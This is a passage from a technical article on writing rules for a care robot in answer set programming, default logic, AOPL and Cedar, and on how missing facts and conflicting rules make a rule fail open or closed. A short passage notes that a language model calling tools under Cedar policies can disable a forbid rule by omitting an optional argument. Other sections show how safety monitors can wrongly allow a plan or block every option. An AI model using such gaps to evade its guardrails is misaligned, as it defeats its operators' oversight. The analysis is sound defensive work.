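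Deleting the heads of the last three rules turns them into constraints and leaves no answer set. The solver reports that there is no solution, but not which rule the robot should give up. If the robot stands still because it has no plan, it is in effect following the plan to wait, in which it doesn't respond to the smoke alarm.

With the violations kept, the author can attach penalties to them:

```
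penalty(privacy,3).  penalty(quiet,1).  penalty(alarm,5).
:~ broken(R), penalty(R,P). [P,R]
```

The sign `:~` introduces a weak constraint, which adds a penalty to an answer set instead of removing it. Here the penalty is P for each broken rule R. Including R in the brackets makes the solver count two broken rules separately even if their penalties are equal. The plan with the lowest total penalty, 1, is to phone the carer. Its answer set contains `broken(quiet)`, so anyone who later asks about the night call can see that it broke the quiet rule.

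The two methods can be used together. Adding `:- broken(alarm).` rules out waiting, and the solver then compares the other two plans. A constraint suits a rule that nothing may outweigh, provided some plan always complies with it. The author can test this by running the program on difficult combinations of facts and looking for cases with no answer set.

### Obligations as constraints

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, rely on constraints throughout. Their subject is deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, in which sensible-looking norms can lead to absurd conclusions. They translate the three kinds of norm as follows:

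| Norm | Constraint | What an answer set must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` | it contains `p` |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` | it contains `-p` |
| p is permitted | `:- -p.` | it does not contain `-p` |

Constraints can rule out answer sets but can't add conclusions to them, so writing duties as constraints avoids some paradoxes of deontic logic. In Ross's paradox, for example, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it under standard deontic logic. If the duty is written as the constraint `:- not mail.`, no duty that mentions burning can be derived from it.

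Chisholm's paradox is harder. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Standard deontic logic derives both a duty to tell them and a duty not to. Gupta and colleagues write:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

Like the `falsity` rule, the first line rejects any answer set in which Jones does not go, unless he fails to go for some independent reason. The last line supplies that reason, so the reduct omits the first line. Either `tell` or `-tell` may be assumed, but only `-tell` satisfies the third line. The only answer set is {`-go`, `-tell`}, which is consistent.

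Gupta and colleagues claim that this approach resolves the decades-old paradoxes "simply and elegantly". Besides Chisholm's paradox, they treat Forrester's, in which a murderer ought to at least kill gently, and Sartre's dilemma, in which a man ought to both join the French Resistance and stay with his aged mother. They argue that Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan paradox are not really paradoxes.

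The encoding avoids the contradictions, but it handles a violated norm poorly. If we delete the first line of the program, so that Jones never had a duty to go, the answer set is still {`-go`, `-tell`}. It therefore doesn't show whether Jones neglected his duty or never had one. Gupta and colleagues intend a violated obligation to drop out, and compare this to what a person would do. But an inspector investigating what went wrong needs the obligation to stay on record.

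The problem is worse in planning. When Gupta and colleagues remove the last line and let the program choose freely, they find two acceptable worlds, one in which Jones goes and tells and one in which he does neither, and nothing in the program ranks the first above the second. A planner can therefore cancel the duty to go by choosing not to go. Similarly, a bathroom ban written this way would stop applying whenever the robot entered the bathroom.

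Their longer example, about a borrowed car, does better by naming the excuses. The borrower has to return the car by noon. If he falls ill, a separate rule derives `fail_to_return_by_noon`, which disables the constraint and remains in the answer set as a record. If he is late without an excuse, no rule derives that atom and the program has no answer set. The program can therefore describe excused failures, but not the unexcused ones that an inspector most needs to see.

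Permissions are also awkward in this encoding. The constraint `:- -enter.` removes every plan in which the robot explicitly declines to enter. If the planner must choose either `enter` or `-enter`, permission to enter becomes a duty to enter.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain how a fallback duty differs from an exception. In their example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one anyway, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea is an exception and may have a fence without breaking any rule. Elsewhere, a white fence meets the fallback duty but still violates the ban on fences. Hatschka and colleagues encode norms as weak constraints, so an answer set is still penalized for a broken norm. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, instead extend answer set programming with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission.

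The bathroom program can express a fallback duty with the violation atom. If the robot has entered against the ban, it should leave at once:

```
must_leave :- broken(privacy).
```

The answer set then contains the ban, the violation and the duty that follows from the violation. This works because `forbidden` and `do(enter)` are separate atoms, one for the norm and one for the action, so both can be true.

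### AOPL and the price of breaking a rule

The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008, builds in the same separation. Its statements say what an agent is permitted or obliged to do, and a translation turns them into an answer set program. Strict statements have no exceptions. Defeasible ones, marked "normally", can have them, and the author can state which of two defeasible rules prevails. The bathroom rule becomes:

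```
b1: normally ¬permitted(enter) if occupied
b2: normally permitted(enter) if fallen, ¬carer
prefer(b2, b1)
```

In case 2, `b2` overrides `b1` and explicitly permits entry. In cases 1 and 3, the condition of `b2` is false, so `b1` forbids entry. When the bathroom is empty, neither rule applies and the policy leaves entry unspecified. Handling the burst pipe takes two more lines, one to permit entry and one to prefer that permission to `b1`.

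AOPL assumes a complete description of the current state, so the record has to establish `¬carer` before `b2` can apply. In this respect, AOPL is closer to the classical formula than to the two-line program.

Without the `prefer` line, case 2 would have two answer sets, one permitting entry and the other forbidding it. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) gives the ability to detect such ambiguities as a reason to use AOPL rather than write norms directly as weak constraints.

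In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) stress that a strict prohibition is not a constraint in the answer set program. The agent can violate it, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) added these penalties to the language. For the bathroom ban, a policy writer might write `penalty(b1, 3)`. The translated program then contains a general rule that a plan incurs a policy rule's penalty if it includes an action at a step where that policy rule applies and prohibits the action. Two similar rules cover obligatory actions that the plan omits and actions that it includes despite an obligation to avoid them. Each penalty is labelled with its policy rule and time step, so the output shows what the plan violated and when.

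#### Penalties for a self-driving car

Tummala and Inclezan tested the method on a simulated car in a town with fourteen locations. The policy has eleven rules, and each violation adds one to three penalty points. The penalty for speeding is one point at less than 10 mph over the limit, two at 10 to 19 mph, and three at 20 mph or more. In non-emergency mode the solver minimises penalties first and travel time second. In emergency mode it reverses the order, so saving one unit of time outweighs any number of penalty points.

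On one journey, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points. The car ignored a "Do not enter" sign and drove at 45 mph where the limit was 15. The non-emergency plan incurred no penalty points but took 67 units of time, partly because the car waited for a stopped school bus.

Without a safeguard, a plan made in emergency mode could sacrifice pedestrians to save time, so Tummala and Inclezan gave the rules about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of 50 points and added a constraint that eliminates any plan incurring it. They suggest that policy makers could replace that constraint with a weak constraint of the highest priority for trolley-style dilemmas, in which every option harms someone.

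This protects people only where a flagged rule applies. In another emergency scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the end of a road with a 25 mph limit. In the chosen plan, the car drives down that road at 85 mph and then stops for them. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan, which ignores policies in its risky mode, chose 65 mph on the same road and did not stop. Under the new scheme, 65 mph would have taken the same time as 85, because all speeds above 55 count as equally fast, and it would have carried the same three-point penalty. The scheme therefore did not favor the slower speed. Tummala and Inclezan chose the point scale for illustration and want experts in ethics and traffic to set the real values.

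All tests used the clingo solver on a computer with 16 GB of memory, and times were averaged over ten runs per scenario. In a second domain, an agent finds its way through nine rooms with locked doors and fires. The table gives the range of average times across both modes, in seconds.

| Test | Penalty framework | After a speed-up | Earlier framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 | not tested | 2.3–3.4 |
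| Traffic, 6 speeds, 10 scenarios | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Traffic, 11 speeds, 3 scenarios | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 | 0.6–1.2 |

The earlier framework is slower in the rooms, probably because it computes more complicated measures of compliance. It is faster in traffic because it doesn't optimise speed, and it sometimes drives at 5 mph where the limit is 25. The speed-up came from ignoring rules about actions the car could not physically perform at a given step. Even with the speed-up, planning takes several seconds, which is acceptable for choosing a route but far too long for reacting to a child in the road.

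#### Changing modes and explaining decisions

Human controllers may want to change, partway through a task, how strictly an agent follows its rules. Glaze and Inclezan simulated a mining robot that is supposed to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. Safe mode allows only low-risk locations, and the plan takes 14 steps. Normal mode also allows medium-risk locations, and the plan takes 12. In risky mode, the robot ignores the rules, including the order of collection, and the plan takes seven. When the controller switches modes, the robot replans from that step. The program still evaluates earlier actions under the mode that was in force when the robot took them.

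Merhout and Inclezan's program schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies and uses penalties to explain its decisions. The penalty for understaffing a shift is five points plus one for each missing nurse, so a shift that needs three nurses and has one gets seven points. A separate constraint rules out shifts with no nurses. If someone asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the program adds a constraint that forbids that day off and computes a new schedule. The new schedule breaks the policy that her first weekly day off should be a Saturday, and the program gives this as the reason.

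The method is less reliable when the solver runs out of time. For a question about another nurse, Howard, the solver could not finish, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the last schedule found. The program still reported that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search cannot establish, and added only a note that other schedules might violate different policies. In a survey of twelve people, nine said that the explanation about Howard made sense straight away, but five wanted more information.

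### What answer set programming gives up

Default logic and circumscription accept any classical formula as a fact. Answer set programs accept only rules, although many solvers also allow "or" in the head. That is enough for the sensor in the wall between two bathrooms:

```
fallen(a) | fallen(b).
forbidden(R) :- occupied(R), not exception(R).
exception(R) :- fallen(R), not carer(R).
```

With both rooms occupied and no carer recorded, there are two answer sets. One has a fall in room a and a ban on room b, and the other has a fall in room b and a ban on room a. Neither ban holds in both answer sets, so the robot has a reason to knock on both doors, as it did under circumscription. Under Reiter's defaults both bans remained in place, so the correspondence with default logic does not extend to rules with "or" in the head. Likewise, for the robot with one broken arm, the program written with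 "or" has two answer sets, each with one usable arm, whereas in Reiter's logic it followed that both arms were usable.

More complicated formulas need rewriting with extra atoms, and some classical inferences are lost. Rules work only from body to head, so `-forbidden` does not let the program conclude that the bathroom is empty. The program also handles only individuals it can name, so "Some carer has a key" becomes a choice among the carers on file, which excludes a relief carer whom nobody has entered.

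The other main restriction is that most solvers first replace the variables in each rule with every suitable name or number, a step called grounding. For four bathrooms, the two rules about R become eight. A rule with k variables that each have n possible values can produce up to nᵏ copies. Comparing the time of an alarm with the time of entry, to the second, over a whole day involves two variables with 86,400 values each, which give about 7.5 billion combinations. Grounders leave out combinations that the facts already exclude, but the rule's author may still have to use minutes instead of seconds. In Tummala and Inclezan's traffic tests, going from six possible speeds to eight multiplied the solving time by about two or more in eight of ten non-emergency scenarios.

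Without an upper limit, grounding may never finish. Eiter and colleagues give a two-line example:

```
p(a).
p(f(X)) :- p(X).
```

The second line produces `p(f(a))`, then `p(f(f(a)))`, and so on forever. A rule that every moment has a next moment also produces endless terms, so planning programs usually set a maximum number of steps. If the only safe plan takes eleven steps and the limit is ten, the solver will not find it.

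Some newer systems avoid part of this problem. Gupta and colleagues run their programs on s(CASP), which answers queries without grounding, and one version of their car example treats time as continuous. Potassco's *flingo Stable* describes a solver with integer variables that are not grounded. As in the rest of answer set programming, such a variable has a value only if the program justifies it.

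## Deciding what happens when a fact is unknown

Suppose the fall detector stops transmitting while somebody is in the bathroom. The robot's record then contains `occupied`, but neither `fallen` nor its negation, and it does not mention a carer. The five languages handle this record differently:

| Version of the rule | Verdict on entry | Conclusion about a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Classical formula | none | none |
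| Default logic | forbidden | none |
| Circumscription, `fallen` varying | forbidden | she has not fallen |
| Circumscription, `fallen` fixed | none | none |
| Autoepistemic logic | forbidden | the robot does not believe she has |
| Answer set program with `not` | forbidden | none |
| Answer set program with `-fallen` | no ban | none |

The last row refers to a stricter program, which imposes the ban only if the record shows that the occupant has not fallen or that a carer is there:

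```
forbidden :- occupied, -fallen.
forbidden :- occupied, carer.
```

The original two-line program fails closed, since the ban stays in force when the detector isn't working. The stricter program fails open if the robot enters whenever the program doesn't derive a ban. With the classical formula, the outcome depends on other software. The robot stays outside if that software requires proof that entry is permitted, but goes in if the software stops it only when a ban is proved.

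This record is the same as case 1 of the original test, where the expected verdict was "forbidden". Whoever wrote that verdict had already decided to fail closed, perhaps without noticing.

### Four ways to write a condition

*Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added strong negation, written `-p`, because logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. Gupta and colleagues list what it can express when combined with default negation, written `not p`. `p` means that p is true, `not -p` that it may be true, `not p` that it may be false, and `-p` that it is false. `not p` and `not -p` together mean that p is unknown.

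When the record contains nothing about p, the conditions `p` and `-p` both fail, while `not p` and `not -p` both hold. A rule that depends on a fall can therefore use `fallen`, which requires a report of the fall, or `not -fallen`, which also holds when there is no report. Similarly, a rule that depends on the absence of a fall can use `-fallen`, which requires a report that there was no fall, or `not fallen`, which also holds when there is no report.

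In default logic, the corresponding choice is whether to put `¬fallen` in the prerequisite or the justification, and in autoepistemic logic it is between `L ¬fallen` and `¬L fallen`.

### Why `not` does not always fail closed

Eiter and colleagues discuss McCarthy's example of a walker at a railway crossing, which comes down to a choice between two rules:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
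```

Under the first rule, a walker who has not noticed an approaching train steps onto the tracks. Under the second, she waits until she can establish that no train is coming. Eiter and colleagues prefer the second rule in critical situations like this one. Default negation allows an action here when a fact is unknown, whereas in the bathroom ban it blocked one.

Whenever `-p` holds, `not p` also holds, which *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* calls the coherence principle. Replacing `-p` with `not p` therefore lets a rule apply in more cases, which makes a ban stricter but a permission looser. An exception to a ban works like a permission, so `not carer` in the fall rule lifts the ban when nobody knows whether a carer is there.

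Strong negation in the crossing rule is also not enough by itself. Gomez Alvarez compares several small versions of the program in *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*. With only `cross :- -train`, the walker does not cross. Adding `-train :- not train` makes her cross again, because the program now treats every unreported train as absent. An inspector therefore has to check every rule that can derive `-train`, as well as the crossing rule.

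### Choosing by the worse error

An author can take each condition, including those inside exceptions, suppose that the fact is missing, and compare the harm from wrongly treating it as true with the harm from wrongly treating it as false. She then writes the condition so that a missing fact leads to the less harmful error.

| Missing fact | If the robot wrongly treats it as true | If the robot wrongly treats it as false | Condition to write |
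|---|---|---|---|
| `occupied` | it stays out of an empty bathroom | it walks in on somebody | `not -occupied` in the ban |
| `carer` | a fallen person gets no help | it intrudes although help is there | `not carer` in the exception |
| `fallen` | it intrudes on somebody who is well | a fallen person gets no help | `-fallen` in the ban, or ask |

The row for `occupied` shows a weakness in the earlier programs. Their bans all have `occupied` as a condition, so they don't apply when the occupancy sensor is dead. Writing `not -occupied` instead keeps the robot out until something confirms that the bathroom is empty.

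For `fallen`, failing closed protects the occupant's privacy but may leave her on the floor. If an injury matters more than an intrusion, the procedure favours `-fallen`. But many detectors transmit only alarms and would never report `-fallen`, so the robot could walk in on her during every ordinary visit to the bathroom. The choice therefore depends on how often the fact is missing as well as how bad each error is.

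The underlying problem is that a blank record does not show whether the detector is working. If the detector also sends a regular signal that it is, the author can make the closed-world assumption depend on that signal:

```
-fallen :- occupied, not fallen, detector_ok.
```

If the signal stops arriving, the program no longer concludes that nobody has fallen. In autoepistemic logic, the author could state that the robot would know about a fall, but she had to decide in advance whether that was true for each room. Here the program checks this every time it runs.

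### Asking a person

When the detector is dead, both remaining errors are serious, and a third outcome is better than either:

```
ask :- occupied, not fallen, not -fallen.
```

If the original ban stays as it was, the program derives both `ask` and `forbidden`, so the robot asks a question and already acts on one of the answers. The ban needs another condition:

```
forbidden :- occupied, not exception, not ask.
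exception :- fallen, not carer.
```

This removes the clash, but a robot that enters whenever there is no ban would now go in before anybody had answered, because no ban follows while the question is open. The constraint `:- do(enter), ask.` rules out plans in which the robot enters while it still needs to ask.

The ask rule is also too broad. If a carer is in the bathroom, the ban holds whether or not the occupant has fallen. If a pipe has burst, the robot may enter either way. Adding `not carer` and `not exception` to the ask rule prevents both unnecessary questions:

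| Record, besides `occupied` | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `-fallen` | entry forbidden |
| `fallen` | entry allowed |
| nothing | ask |
| `carer` | entry forbidden |
| `burst` | entry allowed |

The robot can start by asking the occupant through the door. Her answer goes into the record as `fallen` or `-fallen`, and the program then reaches an ordinary verdict. An unconscious person will not answer, so the author also has to decide what follows from silence. If a timer records `no_reply` after two minutes, one more rule lets the robot in:

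```
exception :- no_reply, not -fallen, not carer.
```

This fails open, but only after the robot has tried to find out. If the robot calls through the door on every visit, the family will probably switch it off, so the detector's regular signal is still useful for reducing how often the robot has to ask.

### When the ask rule misses its case

The ask rule has the same form as a rule that Gelfond discussed in 1991. Truszczyński (2011), in *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications*, recounts the example. A college awards scholarships to students with high grades, and to students from underrepresented groups with fair grades. Students with low grades are not eligible. If these rules do not settle a case, the committee interviews the student:

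```
interview(X) :- not eligible(X), not -eligible(X).
```

The college knows only that Mike's grades are fair or high. The program has two answer sets. In one his grades are high and he is eligible, and in the other they are fair and he gets an interview. Only one answer set contains the interview, so a sceptical reader cannot conclude that the committee should interview him, even though nobody knows whether he is eligible.

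The two bathrooms with a detector in the wall between them have the same problem. The report `fallen(a) | fallen(b)` gives one answer set with a fall in room a and a question about room b, and another with the rooms reversed, so neither question appears in both answer sets.

*The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (Denecker, Lierler and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to read an answer set, and this distinction explains the failure. An answer set can describe what an agent believes or one possible state of the world. The ask rule relies on the first reading, where `not fallen(a)` expresses ignorance. With the wall detector, each answer set describes one way the accident may have happened, so `not fallen(a)` means only that the fall was not in room a in that version of events.

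Gelfond's solution was an operator K, which checks all the answer sets together. `K p` holds if p is true in every one of them:

```
ask(R) :- occupied(R), not K fallen(R), not K -fallen(R).
```

Neither fall is in every answer set, so both answer sets now contain both questions. Standard solvers do not accept K, but *eclingo* (2020) describes one that does. Other rules can use the result. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) discusses a rule that makes an appointment for each student known to need an interview, and the robot could similarly phone the carer once it knows it has to ask.

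### How a missing attribute disables a Cedar ban

Cedar, the permission language from AWS, has no value for "unknown". Cutler and colleagues considered a null value for attributes of entities that do not exist, but rejected it as a "billion dollar mistake". Reading a missing attribute raises an error instead, and a policy that raises an error has no effect on the decision ("skip-on-error semantics" in Cedar's security guide).

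The Cedar version of the bathroom rule had a general permission to enter and a ban on entering occupied bathrooms. The ban included the clause `unless { context.fallen && !context.carer }`. Suppose the detector isn't working and the request contains only `occupied: true` and `carer: false`.

1. The general permission has no conditions, so it is true.
2. The `when` clause of the ban is true, so Cedar goes on to the `unless` clause.
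3. There it tries to read `context.fallen`, which does not exist, and raises an error.
4. Cedar drops the ban, finds a true permit policy and no true forbid policy, and allows entry.

The proved guarantee that a forbid policy overrides any permit policy still holds, because it covers only forbid policies that evaluate to true. An error in a permit policy fails closed because it removes a permission, but an error in a forbid policy fails open because it removes a prohibition. This behaviour is deliberate, and Cedar's source code includes a test that requires the decision to remain "allow" when a forbid policy reads a missing attribute. According to a comment in the code, the developers debated other ways of handling errors.

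Even the order of two conditions can change the decision. If a carer is in the bathroom and the detector has failed, the ban above raises an error and the robot may enter. If the `unless` clause instead contains `!context.carer && context.fallen`, Cedar evaluates the first condition as false, skips the second, and keeps the ban. The two versions are equivalent when the record is complete.

*Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a post on the blog One Cloud Please, describes a similar mistake in network security. One policy permits connections to every endpoint. Another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application omits this attribute, rather than setting it to false, when a call comes from elsewhere. The second policy therefore raises an error on the calls it was meant to stop and never blocks anything.

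Failing closed can also have bad results, as another example in the post shows. A policy permits logins from the primary site, or from anywhere by an emergency account, but its author has misspelled the attribute that identifies the account. Normally the first condition is true, so Cedar never evaluates the second. When the primary site is unavailable, the policy raises an error and the emergency account cannot log in.

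#### Remedies

Cedar's validator can find such mistakes before anybody uses the policies. The policy author supplies a schema, which lists the attributes a request may contain and marks which are optional. The validator then rejects policies that misspell an attribute or read an optional one without first checking that it exists. According to Cedar's documentation, validation is optional, so a policy that fails it can still run. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that the guarantee against such errors also covers only requests that conform to the schema. If the schema marks `fallen` as required and a failed detector leaves it out, the error can still occur.

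A `has` test checks for the attribute within the policy:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Enter", resource)
when   { context.occupied }
unless { context has fallen && context.fallen &&
         !(context has carer && context.carer) };
```

If `fallen` is missing, the `unless` clause is false and the ban applies, as with `not fallen` in answer set programming. If the author instead puts `context has fallen && !context.fallen` in the `when` clause, a missing attribute makes the ban inapplicable, as with `-fallen`. An example forbid policy in Cedar's design documents also tests for two attributes in the `when` clause and does nothing if either is absent. A `has` test prevents the error in both clauses, but its position determines whether the policy fails open or closed.

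*Avoiding the cracks* also suggests always setting the attribute. That works for the network because the application knows where a call came from. In the bathroom, a program that fills in `fallen: false` when the detector is dead would make up a value without a reading and hide the fault.

The post's last suggestion is to override an "allow" when the response includes errors. The robot would then stay outside whenever the detector was dead, which is again the wrong outcome for somebody on the floor. Cedar can answer only "allow" or "deny", so the robot's own software could treat an "allow" with errors as a reason to ask.

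The same weakness matters when Cedar controls an AI agent's tool calls. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can block every tool that no permit policy matches. But if a permit policy matches and a forbid policy reads an optional argument, the language model can disable the ban by omitting that argument.

### How long a verdict stays valid

Unlike a classical proof, a verdict that depends on `not p` holds only for the record from which the program computed it. If the robot derives `forbidden` at 14:02 and the detector reports a fall at 14:03, the derivation is still correct for the earlier record, but the robot must no longer act on it. A permission that depends on `not carer` also lapses if a carer arrives while the robot is still in the corridor. The robot should therefore recompute the verdict whenever a fact arrives, and again at the door.

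Using strong negation throughout solves only part of this. A conclusion derived without any `not` still holds when facts are added, as long as they do not contradict the record. But `-fallen` describes one moment, and the occupant may fall a minute later. If the program keeps the old report with the new one, the record contains both `fallen` and `-fallen`, and the program has no answer set. New reports have to replace old ones, or each report needs a timestamp.

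Anyone who stores a verdict as part of a safety case should also store the facts whose absence it relied on. The ban in case 1, for example, relied on the absence of `fallen` and of `burst`. An inspector can then see which stored verdicts a new fact affects. Eiter and colleagues mention that some programs split into a lower part that supplies facts to an upper part, so the lower part's results can be kept when a change affects only the upper part.

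A proof about the rules stays valid longer than a proof of one verdict. In the two-line program, each of the atoms `occupied`, `fallen` and `carer` can be known true, known false or unknown, which gives 27 possible records. A program can check all 27 and confirm that the ban never follows when the record contains `fallen` but not `carer`. New reports about these atoms cannot invalidate this result, because it covers every record they could produce. The check needs repeating only if the rules change.

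Even this proof covers only what is in the record. If the detector takes up to 20 seconds to report a fall and the robot recomputes its verdict every five seconds, the ban can remain in force for up to 25 seconds after the occupant falls. The kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues propose would need a world model that includes this delay and the chance that the detector never reports the fall.

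## Rules that conflict: several answers, or none

In every version of the bathroom rule so far, a single author knew about both the ban and the fall, and wrote the ban so that it would give way. Suppose instead that two people write the rules separately. The family wants privacy, a visiting nurse wants the robot to reach anyone who falls, and neither mentions the other's rule:

```
occupied : forbidden / forbidden
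fallen : ¬forbidden / ¬forbidden
```

In case 2, the facts `occupied` and `fallen` satisfy the prerequisites of both defaults. If the robot applies the ban first, it adds `forbidden`. This contradicts the justification of the nurse's default, so that default can't apply, and the facts together with `forbidden` form an extension. If the robot applies the nurse's default first, it adds `¬forbidden`, which blocks the ban and gives a second extension. There is no third extension, because both defaults would still be applicable in a set that contained neither `forbidden` nor `¬forbidden`.

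Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. They do not count this as a defect of default logic, since the rules give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

Each independent conflict of this kind doubles the number of extensions. In a care home with n bathrooms and a fall in each, the verdict on one room doesn't affect the defaults for another, so every combination of verdicts is an extension. That makes 2ⁿ extensions, or 1,024 for ten rooms. If an inspector takes the ten rooms one at a time, she has only two extensions to read for each, twenty in total, and finds that the same pair of rules causes every conflict.

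### Four policies for a monitor

A safety monitor, the program that approves or blocks each action, has to turn several extensions into one decision. Sceptical reasoning accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every extension, and credulous reasoning accepts it if it holds in at least one. The monitor can use either kind of reasoning to look for either a ban or a permission, so it has four possible policies. In an empty bathroom neither default applies, so the only extension contains neither a ban nor a permission.

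| Policy | Case 1 | Case 2 | Empty bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if any extension contains `forbidden` | block | block | allow |
| Block only if every extension contains `forbidden` | block | allow | allow |
| Allow only if every extension contains `¬forbidden` | block | block | block |
| Allow if any extension contains `¬forbidden` | block | allow | block |

Whether sceptical reasoning is cautious depends on whether the monitor applies it to bans or to permissions. If the monitor enforces only the bans that hold in every answer, it lets the robot into the bathroom whenever the rules conflict. If it instead requires a permission that holds in every answer, it keeps the robot out even when the bathroom is empty, because nobody wrote a rule that permits entry in that case.

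Reiter instead envisaged a reasoner that selects one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that no general procedure can isolate a single extension. An answer set solver routinely isolates one for programs as small as the bathroom rules. But the answer set it returns first depends on how it searches, so an update to the solver could reverse the robot's decision.

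Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, also wants a single answer set, but one that somebody has chosen for a reason. In one of her examples, a statute requires the punishment of killers, another forbids the punishment of minors, and a minor has killed someone:

```
punish  :- killer, not -punish.
-punish :- minor, not punish.
```

The program has one answer set in which the killer is punished and one in which the killer is not. Sceptical reasoning yields only that there is a killer who is a minor, which is no use to a court. Drawing on Kant's philosophy of law, Wright argues that the law must settle such a case, because enforcing an unsettled obligation would be wrongful coercion. The solver lists the answer sets, the responsible authority selects one, and an author then writes the reason into the rules. For a shooting in self-defence, Wright's program at first gives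 one answer set that forbids the shooting and another that permits it. The criminal law settled this long ago, so she adds self-defence as an explicit exception to the murder rule, leaving only the answer set that permits the shooting.

This procedure is good for people drafting rules, but it does not help a robot that meets an unresolved conflict at the bathroom door.

### A cautious monitor can block every option

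Blocking an action if any extension forbids it looks like the safe policy for a robot in that position. It can fail when doing nothing is also an action that the rules cover. Suppose the nurse's rule forbids waiting outside after a fall, and a strict rule ensures that the robot always has one of the two actions open to it:

```
occupied : forbidden(enter) / forbidden(enter)
fallen : forbidden(wait) / forbidden(wait)
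¬(forbidden(enter) ∧ forbidden(wait))
```

In case 2, one extension forbids entering and allows waiting, and the other does the reverse. Either extension alone leaves the robot an allowed action, but the cautious monitor combines the bans from both and blocks both actions.

The robot then stands still, which in effect ranks the family's rule above the nurse's, although nobody decided on that ranking. The cautious policy works well if standing still is harmless, such as when a robot is about to switch on a heater, but not if someone is on the floor.

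The permissive policies can allow too much when a monitor judges actions one at a time. Suppose a strict rule keeps at least one door locked because the resident tends to wander off at night. One default permits the robot to unlock the front door for an ambulance, and another permits it to unlock the back door for a neighbour. Each of the two extensions permits unlocking only one door. A monitor that allows whatever some extension permits will approve unlocking the front door and then the back door, though no extension contains both. To avoid this, the monitor has to record its first decision as a fact before it judges the second action.

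A cautious monitor needs at least one action that no extension forbids, such as calling the carer. The rules' author can check for this in advance by running the rules on every possible record and listing the actions that remain permitted for each. If any list is empty, she has to add a fallback action or resolve the conflict between the rules.

### The Yale shooting problem

A single default can also produce two extensions. The best-known example comes from work on the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. Classical logic allows painting a chair to move it, and moving it to change its colour, unless further axioms rule this out. With M actions and N properties, an author needs almost M × N such axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. For a robot with 20 actions and 50 properties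 to track, that is close to 1,000.

McCarthy proposed to replace them with one default, that a fact stays true through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, and to minimise the abnormalities. In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, who were then at Yale, tested the idea on a short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. They used four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
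2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event remains true after it.

They expected the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the person to die. That model is minimal, but so is another:

| Model | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
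|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | being alive, at the shot |
| Unwanted | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | being loaded, at the wait |

We reach the expected model by starting at the beginning and assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal. The gun is then still loaded at the end of the wait, which makes the shot abnormal. We reach the unwanted model by starting at the end and assuming that nothing is abnormal about the shot. The contrapositive of axiom 3 then implies that the gun was not loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 something abnormal happened to it during the wait.

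Every model of the axioms has at least one abnormality, and neither of these two sets of abnormalities is a subset of the other. Circumscription therefore keeps both models and proves only that the person ends up alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott got the same two answers from default logic, with the default `: ¬ab / ¬ab` in place of minimisation, and from McDermott's non-monotonic logic. Changing how they represented time did not help either. The result surprised them because the usual examples with several extensions contain two rules that exclude each other, whereas here one default conflicts with itself when applied to two events.

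Conflicting rules can cause a safety monitor to allow a dangerous plan. Suppose a robot plans to switch on the hob, wait, and lay a towel on it. If the monitor blocks only plans that start a fire in every minimal model, it will allow this one, because in one of the models the hob goes cold during the wait for no reason.

### How researchers answered it

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun, since the death comes later than the mysterious unloading. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call the approach ad hoc and note that it handles other examples badly. Suppose a pill box is full at eight in the morning and empty at eight in the evening. The preference for late changes implies that somebody took the pills just before the evening check.

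Others repaired circumscription. Lifschitz proposed a version that minimises abnormalities one point at a time, starting with the earliest, and according to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), Baker found a circumscription policy in 1989 that deals with the problem. Hanks and McDermott had already objected to this kind of repair. They thought that a circumscription axiom contributes little if its author has to work out which models she wants before she can write it, and that such axioms usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

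In 1991 Reiter gave a solution in classical logic. For each property, the author writes one axiom that lists everything that can make it true or false. For the gun it might be:

```
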